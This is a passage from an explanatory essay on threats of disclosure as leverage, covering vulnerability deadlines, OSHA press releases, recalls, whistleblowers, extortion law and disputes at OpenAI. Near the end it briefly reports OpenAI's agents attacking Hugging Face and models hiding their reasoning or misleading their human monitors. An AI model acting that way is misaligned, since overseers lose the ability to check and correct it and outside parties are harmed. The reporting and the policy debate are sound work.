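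The argument was reasonable when Project Zero made it, but parts of it are weaker now. Two Pixel flaws that Project Zero reported on 17 March 2026 were still on its unfixed list on 3 November, 141 days after their deadline. Attacks have also become much easier to build. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand describes using a language model to turn the changes in a patch into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

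The same article describes two Linux flaws that attackers exploited soon after publication. In late April 2026 a team published Copy Fail, a flaw that let a 732-byte script take full control of almost any Linux system built since 2017. Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another flaw, Dirty Frag, after agreeing to keep it secret for five days while developers prepared patches. Other people had found the same kind of flaw independently and published it within hours. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

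These cases make it hard to believe that publishing a serious flaw before users have a patch is generally harmless. They don't show how much harm 90-day deadlines do, because none of them involved a vendor missing one. But withholding a flaw doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, since Dirty Frag became public even though Kim kept his side of the agreement.

### Vendors that went to court

Some vendors have tried to stop publication. In 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers. Cisco had released corrected software in April, but it still agreed with Lynn's employer to withdraw the talk and had his slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. Both companies went to court that day, and the next day Lynn accepted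 a permanent injunction against discussing the material further. By then an audience had heard the talk, and copies of the slides soon circulated online.

Lynn had not offered to stay silent if Cisco changed something, so Cisco was fighting publication rather than responding to a threat like Project Zero's. The case still shows how a target can put pressure on a holder. Cisco's influence over Lynn's employer nearly stopped him from giving his talk, and failed only because he was willing to lose his job. The lawsuit came too late to keep the information secret, and drew more attention to it.

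In 2008 the chip maker NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transport and access cards. The court refused that July, and the researchers presented their paper in October, about seven months after they warned the company.

Project Zero has Google's lawyers and money behind it, so suing it to avoid fixing a flaw would be expensive for a vendor. A researcher working alone can't count on that cost to deter vendors. Even if Project Zero's deadlines cause most of the compliance it records, an individual who copied its policy might get considerably less compliance.

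### Shorter deadlines in 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it was replacing the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributed the change to large language models. They help attackers find flaws, so a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which makes the extra 30 days pointless. Project Zero itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

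Other evidence supports the claim that people increasingly find the same flaws. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

Project Zero now publishes flaws on day 90, whether or not the vendor has a patch. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the deadline will shorten to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also removed the grace period, though it may still make exceptions for hardware flaws.

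Fixing a flaw therefore no longer delays publication, but it still makes the coverage less damaging, which is probably enough to persuade most vendors to fix it. However, a vendor that knows it can't finish in time has lost its reason to aim for day 104.

Vendors will have to work much faster to meet the shorter deadlines. Of the 46 reports from 2026 in the table, they closed 21 within 60 days and only 15 within 30. If they had worked at the same speed under a 30-day rule, Project Zero would have published two-thirds of the flaws before they were fixed. The vendors it consulted worried about this. They also said that a harsh deadline might lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. In response, Project Zero phased in the change, calling the schedule "challenging but realistic".

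It will be hard to tell whether the new deadlines work. If attackers are more likely to find a flaw within weeks, a sensible vendor should patch faster even if nobody threatens to publish the flaw. Faster patches in 2028 could result from the 30-day deadline or from the danger that prompted it.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI developer Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Many of its reports go to volunteers who maintain open-source software. A deadline can change which flaw they work on first, but it doesn't give them more time. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher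 Marcus Hutchins warned that Project Zero's policy would eventually make maintainers "burn out and give up".

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. This gives an idea of the backlog, but it isn't a compliance rate, because many deadlines had not arrived and some reports may be false alarms.

Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Anthropic can then prove that it had the evidence all along, which Pesonen couldn't do with the accident study. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic doesn't name the affected project until the disclosure window closes, so the hash puts no public pressure on anyone before then.

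Anthropic has a weaker record of keeping its deadlines. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already past their deadline. The extensions are considerate towards overworked volunteers, but a maintainer who has received one has less reason to believe that Anthropic will keep to the 30-day deadline that starts in January.

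## Publicity about workplace and product safety violations

Project Zero gave every vendor the same deadline, so its records can't show how fast vendors would have worked without one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, unintentionally created a better comparison in 2009, when its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cut-off. The cut-off was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming."

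A factory fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous workplace. It focuses mainly on nearby workplaces in the same industry. If a press release improved safety at those workplaces, later inspections should find fewer violations around the $41,000 factory than around the $39,000 one.

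### Just above and just below the cut-off

The comparison would be invalid if employers could arrange to fall just under the cut-off. OSHA did not announce the cut-off, so employers had no reason to try, and Johnson found no significant difference in past inspections or violations between workplaces on either side of it.

OSHA's offices publicized some fines below the cut-off and failed to publicize many above it, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces within 5 kilometres of one fined just above the cut-off had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years than those near one fined just below it. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without a release.

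Summaries such as the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) quote the 73% without a margin of error, and the margin is wide. The published estimate is 1.68 with a standard error of 0.64, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.9. The lower end is a fall of 19%. The upper end is impossible, because workplaces that average 2.3 violations can't lose 2.9. There is good evidence of some improvement, but its size is uncertain. The effect was smaller over longer distances:

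| Distance from the named workplace | Fewer violations per inspection (standard error) | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 (0.64) | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 (0.41) | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 (0.28) | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 (0.25) | 30% |

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, objected in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, a trade magazine article on the study, that too many variables affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. He also doubted that the effect would last. The cut-off largely answers the first objection, since other variables should be about the same on both sides of it. In the working-paper version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) also found no effect at a series of fake cut-offs or at nearby workplaces in other industries. On whether the effect lasts, the difference at the cut-off was 0.42 violations in the first six months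 and 0.50 in the third year, though each figure has a standard error of about 0.25.

The study's best-known estimate is that one release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspects workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres about 311 times. The release cuts violations there by about 30%, and an earlier study found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These rounded figures give about 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194 inspections, and the unrounded ones presumably give 210.

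The margin of error on the 30% alone gives a range of about 50 to 340 inspections. The 2017 version put the figure at 40 or more, mainly because Johnson then counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometres. He also counts only an OSHA inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, although the neighbours may hear about inspections too. A safer estimate is that a release was worth dozens of inspections and possibly hundreds.

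### Employers that OSHA had not named

The neighbouring employers had not appeared in these releases. Because OSHA never announced the policy to the public, a manager could learn of it only by seeing a release or hearing about one. She then knew that OSHA might do the same to her. Johnson (2014), in *Public Safety Announcements*, an early draft of the study, called this the threat of media coverage. He wrote the expected cost of having violations as

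chance of inspection × (fine + chance of a release × damage to reputation)

An employer that has never seen a release assumes there is no chance of one. After seeing one, it believes there is some chance, which rises with the number of violations, so fixing some of them becomes worthwhile.

This is close to a tacit threat, and it gives better assurance than most that compliance will prevent disclosure. OSHA has nothing to publicize about a plant that has repaired its machines, while the chemical engineer can't prove that she will stay silent about an old test.

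Still, the response seems too large to be explained by managers calculating their risk of publicity. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, and in Johnson's data only about 1% of inspections led to a fine above the cut-off. A typical workplace therefore had less than a one in 10,000 chance of qualifying for a press release in a given year. The chance was higher for dangerous workplaces, but managers may also have overestimated their risk, or the news may have reminded them of rules they had neglected. Michaels thought that some employers would treat a release as a reminder and that others would want to avoid an inspection, which is a different motive from avoiding publicity.

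Johnson also tested whether managers read the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. If so, they should have fixed the kinds of violation that a release described and neglected the rest. Both kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection (standard error 0.11 for each), which seems to count against this explanation, though the kinds in the release fell by 25% and the others by 15% because the former were less common to begin with. Given that difference and the size of the standard errors, managers may have been partly learning what OSHA would check.

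Some testimony suggests that employers feared the publicity itself. In Safety+Health's *Barab*, the OSHA official Jordan Barab says that employers asked lawyers and consultants how to stay out of the releases and were almost always told to make the workplace safe. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, company lawyers told Michaels that their clients worried more about a release than about a fine. Johnson repeats that story third-hand, and both officials were defending their own policy.

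The study gives weaker evidence of an effect on employers that OSHA had already named than on those that feared being named. Named employers had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections (standard error 0.56), but when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the difference was 0.64 (standard error 0.74), which could easily be chance. He had only a few hundred inspections to analyze.

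### Who makes employers care

To find out whose reaction employers were worried about, Johnson divided workplaces within 10 kilometres of a named employer by how often OSHA's inspectors had found a union present in the county between 2005 and 2008. A press release reduced violations by 1.77 per inspection (standard error 0.65) in the more unionized half, while the estimated change in the less unionized half was almost exactly zero (standard error 0.52).

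He got similar results by comparing states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay dues even when a union contract covers them. Violations fell by 1.69 in states without these laws (0.81) and rose by 0.16 in states with them (0.24).

In Johnson's explanation, a worker who reads about a dangerous plant can use the story only if she has some bargaining power. She might demand safer machines or higher pay, or help organize a union. The possibility of a union gives non-union employers a reason to improve safety before their workers organize. In the bargaining model, D is small when the people a disclosure would anger can't do much about it. Someone who threatens to publish therefore needs to know who will read the story and whether those readers can harm the target's interests.

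The American Economic Association's summary goes further, stating that companies made changes only where they faced the threat of union action, which is too strong. In the less unionized counties, the margin of error includes a fall of one violation per inspection. The data from right-to-work states are more informative because they rule out a fall much larger than 0.3 violations per inspection. But the two measures of union strength overlap heavily, so they aren't independent evidence, and places with strong unions also differ in their industries and politics. Johnson found that serious injuries became less common overall after a press release, but the difference between areas with stronger and weaker unions is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

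Companies can also lose customers over publicized violations. One week after OSHA publicized violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks stopped buying from it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Publicity works only if it reaches people. Johnson found larger improvements where the main local newspaper was small, since small papers were more likely to cover a press release.

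Workers with little bargaining power can still complain to safety inspectors. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) used records requests to get more than a million complaints that workers had made to OSHA and its state counterparts between 2003 and 2023. They compared complaints after 554 press releases with complaints after inspections in the same state and industry, at about the same time, that led to fines below the cut-off for a press release. After a release, complaints from the same county and industry rose by about 15%, or 0.83 complaints per release, and stayed higher for about six months. Across all the releases, this amounts to about 460 extra complaints.

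Complaints rose by 19% after releases that told people how to complain, but did not rise significantly after other releases. They rose by 37% when a worker's complaint had led to the original inspection, and by 9% when something else had led to it. This suggests that workers were learning that they could complain and that OSHA might act. Complaints did not rise significantly in states with low union membership, perhaps because workers there had less protection against retaliation.

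These results support the idea that workers turn publicity into pressure, but 0.83 complaints can't account for a 73% fall in violations. They are also slightly at odds with Johnson's, because inspections that began with a complaint found 21% more violations in total after a release, while the neighbouring workplaces in Johnson's study had fewer. Part of the difference is that OSHA carried out 14% more of these inspections, and complaints probably lead inspectors to the worst workplaces. Johnson's estimate for inspections that OSHA had planned in advance avoids this problem, because a complaint can't trigger them. Fines from those inspections fell by about 43%, nearly the same as for all inspections, but this estimate is less certain (p = 0.07).

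### What managers said they feared

Johnson inferred employers' fears from inspection records, whereas Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite had interviewed executives about publicity crises for *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), their study of 17 large companies that had gone through one.

The executives generally did not describe serious financial damage. They were more concerned about the company's loss of prestige, and also about poor morale and the time senior managers spent dealing with the crisis. Most of the companies reformed, typically by tightening their internal rules and compliance procedures.

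If prestige matters this much, a threat to publish could influence a company even when the story would barely affect its sales. But managers in right-to-work states presumably care about their standing too, and Johnson found no improvement there. Disgrace may matter more to executives of famous companies than to the manager of a small plant, who has to worry about his workers.

The interviews are also weaker evidence than the cut-off. Many of the companies were dealing with prosecutions, lawsuits or official inquiries at the same time, which might have produced the same reforms without any publicity. Executives also have some reason to tell researchers that they care more about their company's reputation than about money. In any case, the publicity had already happened, so the reforms were responses to actual disclosure rather than to a threat of it.

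### Regulators that threaten publicity to get a recall

OSHA's releases were only an implied threat to other employers, but the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can threaten a company directly. It generally can't order a recall without a hearing, which may take years, so it asks companies to recall products voluntarily. If a company refuses, the agency can warn the public on its own.

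A recall is also public, so the company can't avoid publicity by agreeing to one. By agreeing, it gets a joint announcement that offers customers a remedy, which is less damaging than a government warning about a company that won't act. This is the case in the bargaining model where exposure is certain either way and the target complies to make it milder.

In 2021 the CPSC asked the exercise company Peloton to recall its Tread+ treadmill, and Peloton resisted. On 17 April the agency told people with small children or pets to stop using the machine, citing 39 incidents and the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. On 5 May it recalled about 125,000 treadmills, and its chief executive said it had been a mistake to resist. The threat of a public warning had failed, and Peloton agreed to the recall only after the agency issued the warning. Peloton could still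 limit the damage by complying, because the warning would have stood for as long as the company resisted.

Ford's recall of the Pinto looks more like a successful threat, though Ford had plenty of other reasons to recall the car. In May 1978 the US road safety regulator made an initial finding that the car's fuel tank was unsafe and scheduled a public hearing for 14 June. Ford announced a recall of 1.5 million cars on 9 June. The hearing date worked much like a disclosure deadline, but a magazine had already exposed the problem in 1977, and in February 1978 a jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford (a judge later reduced the award).

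Publicity of this kind, including OSHA's releases, can harm a company before anyone has proved anything against it. One of OSHA's *News Releases* for August 2026 announces $496,000 in proposed fines against a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer. Employers can contest proposed fines, but if they win, few newspapers will give the result as much space as the accusation.

The harm can also spread to producers whose goods are safe. In November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary warned that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained traces of a weedkiller. Sales collapsed across the country, although most of the crop turned out to be clean. The government later compensated growers.

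A threat of publicity may be even less fair than publicity itself, because it can make an innocent company give up its defence. Suppose a recall would cost a company $5 million and a public warning would cost it $20 million. The company will agree to the recall even if it is certain it would win at a hearing, and nobody will find out that the product was safe.

The usual argument against waiting for proof before publicizing a hazard is that people keep using the product while the company defends itself. If the product is dangerous, customers who don't know about the dispute may be hurt. US law attempts a compromise for consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information that identifies it, take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair, and publicize any retraction as widely as the error.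 Consumer groups complain that companies use the notice period to argue over the wording while the hazard stays secret.

The reply is persuasive when a warning lets people protect themselves, for example by unplugging a treadmill. It is weaker when an employer has already repaired the machine and the main purpose of naming it is to frighten other employers. Even that purpose is hard to dismiss, because Johnson's results suggest that frightening other employers made their workplaces safer. But the publicity then harms the named employer for the benefit of strangers, which is easier to justify after the employer has had a chance to contest the finding.

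### Findings that the regulator already has

OSHA could write its press releases because its inspectors had already been inside the workplace. They had seen hazards such as a missing guardrail, and a newspaper could report these as official findings. But a company that keeps an incident report in its own files controls the evidence, and it can deny that the report exists or dispute an insider's account of it.

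The easiest way to avoid exposure depends on whether it would come from an inspection or an incident report. An employer worried that an inspector will see a missing guardrail will usually find it easiest to install one. A company worried about an incident report can fix the cause of the incident or restrict access to the report, and restricting access may take very little effort. Johnson's results can't show how many companies would restrict access.

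Complaints to OSHA narrow this gap for some kinds of information. About a third of the complaints in Heese and Leonelli's data led to an inspection, in which an official could check the worker's report. Inspectors can check for a hazard that is still there when they arrive. If the danger was a single past event recorded only in the company's logs, they need access to those logs.

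## Insiders: retaliation, and the law on threats

Usually only an employee can tell an inspector which logs to ask for. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers to help governments design a reporting office for AI. At least 27 worked for the organization they reported. Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from Wikipedia's list of whistleblowers and a similar list from the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth concern safety violations. They typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on interviews and news reports for each case, and they recorded a motive only where the evidence was good. Many of their results are ranges to allow for the unclear cases.

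At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly on moral grounds, and at least ten had a grudge. Money played a role in eight cases (27%), but it might have been the only motive in just one, Harry Markopolos's report on Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Rewards could still be important, because only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

At least 17 of the insiders faced retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six, and four (13%) received death threats, including employees of an aircraft engine maker, a nuclear services company and a Swiss bank. Between 13 and 17 damaged their careers, while between five and nine did better afterwards. These risks make an employee's threat to publish less credible, but if the company dismisses her first, she has less to lose.

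Thirty cases are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Even in a random sample of all whistleblowers, four death threats in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 30%, and eight financial motives with 14% to 44%. These cases were also famous, and death threats help to make a case famous, so 13% is probably too high an estimate for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker also warn that they included only successful whistleblowers, which leaves out anyone whose employer frightened them into silence.

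They did not record conditional threats, and an employee whose threat worked would have had little reason to become a public whistleblower. The nearest evidence is where people took their information. Fifteen first went to someone inside the organization and 15 to someone outside. At least 25 made their last report to an outsider, so at least ten of the 15 who began inside gave up on internal channels. That share, two-thirds or more, probably overstates how often internal reports fail, because people whose internal reports succeed rarely become famous.

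### Pressure and extortion

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. An employee who instead asked the company for that money in return for not reporting it would be committing a federal crime. Threatening to report the company unless it makes repairs may or may not be legal, depending partly on where the employee makes the demand.

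The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state criminal law, defines criminal coercion to include threatening to expose a secret that would damage someone's business reputation, with the purpose of unlawfully restricting that person's freedom of action. The chemical engineer's threat fits this definition fairly well. She has a defence, however, if she believes the secret is true and her purpose is limited to making the company behave in a way reasonably related to it, for example by ending the misconduct or making good a wrong. The defence should cover a demand for new valves, but not a demand that the plant hire her brother.

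States have altered the template. New York's version of the defence covers threats to bring criminal charges but doesn't mention threats to reveal secrets.

Under federal law, whether her threat is a crime depends more on what she asks for. One statute, 18 U.S.C. § 873, makes it a crime to demand "money or other valuable thing" in exchange for not reporting a violation of federal law. Another, § 875(d), covers threats sent across state lines to injure someone's reputation, if the sender intends to extort money or something else of value. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a woman demanded $40 million from a celebrity in exchange for not telling a tabloid that he was her father. The appeals court held that a threat must be wrongful to count as extortion under § 875(d), and that it may not be wrongful if the sender has a genuine claim connected to the threatened disclosure. For example,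 a customer with a faulty product may threaten to complain to a consumer bureau unless the manufacturer honours the warranty.

The First Amendment gives reformers some further protection. A Chicago community group once handed out leaflets near an estate agent's home, accusing him of frightening white homeowners into selling. It wanted him to sign a promise to stop soliciting in the neighbourhood. The Illinois courts banned the leaflets, partly because they were coercive. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the US Supreme Court lifted the ban and held that speech does not lose the amendment's protection just because it is intended to coerce. But the group was already publishing, and it hadn't asked for money.

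In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or an intent to cause loss. Only gains and losses of money or other property count. The engineer gains no money or property from new valves, but the company has to spend $10 million on them, and a prosecutor might call this an intended loss. Even then, her demand is warranted if she believes both that she has reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to press it. The test is what she actually believes, so an engineer who sincerely thinks she is preventing an explosion would have a good answer to the charge.

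English courts have convicted people who demanded a change of conduct instead of money. In 2009 a court jailed seven animal-rights activists for conspiring to blackmail companies into cutting ties with an animal-testing laboratory. Their campaign had included hoax bombs and false accusations of child abuse, which are very different from a genuine test report.

### The engineer's demand in three versions

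In each version the engineer gives the company 60 days to meet her demand before she sends the valve report to the press.

| Demand | Model Penal Code | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| New valves | Defence available | Probably no offence, as she seeks no money or property | Probably no offence if she believes the demand and threat are proper |
| New valves and a $50,000 settlement | Defence if she honestly claims the money as compensation for related harm | Depends on whether she has a genuine claim | Depends on whether she believes she is owed the money and that the threat is proper |
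| $50,000 for her silence | Theft by extortion | Extortion, if she uses interstate communications | Blackmail, with up to 14 years in prison |

If she also asks for a $50,000 settlement, the lawfulness of her demand depends on why she wants the money. If a jammed valve scalded her, the money could be compensation, which the Model Penal Code's separate section on theft by extortion lets her claim. Her demand would also resemble the warranty claim in *Jackson*. However, § 873 has no explicit exception for people with a claim, so she would be unwise to offer silence about a federal offence in return. If no valve hurt her, the $50,000 is payment for silence, and asking for repairs as well doesn't make the demand lawful.

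In 2019, the lawyer Michael Avenatti threatened to hold a press conference about Nike's payments to the families of young basketball players. He demanded that Nike pay his client, a coach, $1.5 million and hire Avenatti and another lawyer to run an internal investigation for at least $15 million. An internal investigation is a respectable reform, but Avenatti had no claim to the fee. A jury convicted him of extortion in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2023.

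A settlement can't guarantee the company complete silence either. SEC rules, for example, forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. If the engineer promises never to speak to a regulator, a court may refuse to enforce that promise, leaving the company with only her word. The law therefore weakens the company's assurance that she will stay silent, which is necessary for a threat to work in bargaining models.

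### Reporting and threatening to report

The engineer can lose her job even if her threat is lawful. Whistleblower statutes usually list whom an employee may inform, and they often leave out newspapers. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious risks at frontier AI developers when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. If one of them tells her manager about the danger and adds that she will call a reporter in 60 days, the report to her manager is protected, but her employer can say it dismissed her for the threat.

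Some laws go further and protect employees before they disclose anything. New York and New Jersey protect an employee who "discloses, or threatens to disclose" certain wrongdoing to a supervisor or a public body. The US law on consumer products covers someone who is about to inform the government. These laws would help an engineer who threatened to call the safety inspectorate, but they don't cover a threat to call the press.

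One argument for leaving conditional threats unprotected is that legislators want information about hazards to reach an agency that can check it. If the engineer's threat succeeds, the inspectorate may never hear about the valves, including those in other plants. But a company can often repair a valve much faster than an agency can order it to. New York also generally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, and an employer that receives such a notice can infer that a report may follow.

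Employers can also discipline an insider for conduct connected with a protected disclosure. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a technology teacher at an English school broke into its computer system to prove that it was insecure, and then told the headmaster. The Court of Appeal held that the law protected what he disclosed but not the break-in, so the school could discipline him for breaking in.

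AI staff face another gap in protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover violations of the law, and many of the dangers that worry these employees aren't illegal.

### Exit agreements and published policies

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. In this case OpenAI made the conditional threat, to secure silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

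The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Within a week, OpenAI said that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises. OpenAI was responding to an actual disclosure, and none of the accounts describe Kokotajlo offering to keep quiet if the company changed its terms. The reform also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a penalty that it said it had never imposed. It didn't change how OpenAI tested or released its models, but it did lower the financial risk of future disclosures by former staff.

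In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo's comments to reporters in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). The letter's requests included an end to non-disparagement agreements, an anonymous way to reach the board, and freedom to speak publicly without retaliation, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*.

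The signatories asked that employees be free to go to the public until their companies had an adequate anonymous process, and accepted that employees should use that process first once it existed. This comes close to a tacit threat, since it offers companies some control over publicity in return for a reform. But the signatories claimed only a right to publish, and did not say they had a particular secret to reveal.

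In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, led a campaign asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. It put pressure on them by pointing out that OpenAI had already published its policy and most of its competitors had not, without threatening to disclose anything. Outsiders can assume that a large company has some whistleblowing policy, so refusing to publish it looks worse than saying nothing about a test that may never have taken place. OpenAI published an expanded policy in January 2026, which the campaign may have encouraged, but it had published the original well before the campaign began. Nine months later, OpenAI and three of its researchers were in a public dispute about which outsiders its staff could talk to, and how.

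### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI fired all three researchers.

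Some of their contact with Greenblatt was part of their work. OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni had written a proposal that companies avoid AI designs whose reasoning humans can't inspect. He says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it.

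OpenAI first said that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. It later told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders insist that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out."

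The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak says the company's explanation concerned how he communicated with METR, but was given only verbally and without details. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's firing unclear.

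Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter, in which the three also deny being the source for The Information. Greenblatt denies it too.

OpenAI suspected disclosure, the researchers denied it, and neither side has reported a threat to disclose. Both accounts of the firings could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about approved messaging apps without revealing a secret, and a company can enforce that rule mainly against people it finds troublesome. A written finding that identified the information allegedly disclosed, the recipient and the rule would make the two accounts much easier to assess, but OpenAI has not published one.

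OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. This difficulty is also a reason not to count all these cases as retaliation, because some people who raise concerns will also have broken rules.

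The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to embed outside safety assessors, preserve humans' ability to monitor its models and keep an open dialogue with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already promised access for outside evaluators on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter should not be credited with a reform, though it may have made that promise harder to abandon.

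Publicity also prompted 20 House Democrats to write to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, their letter also cites two OpenAI employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees' internal warning, which came with no known threat to go public, apparently failed. Such a threat might have worked better, but it might equally have got both employees dismissed sooner.

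### Anonymous warnings in November

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their human monitors a misleading version of it.

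These sources went to the press and, as far as the story shows, did not first give either company a condition to meet. Anonymity offered them some protection, but it also means that readers can't tell how many of the two dozen were current employees or had seen the tests themselves, and that the companies can't identify the sources to negotiate with them. If the sources had wanted a particular reform in return for silence, they would have had to make the demand privately and risk exposing themselves.

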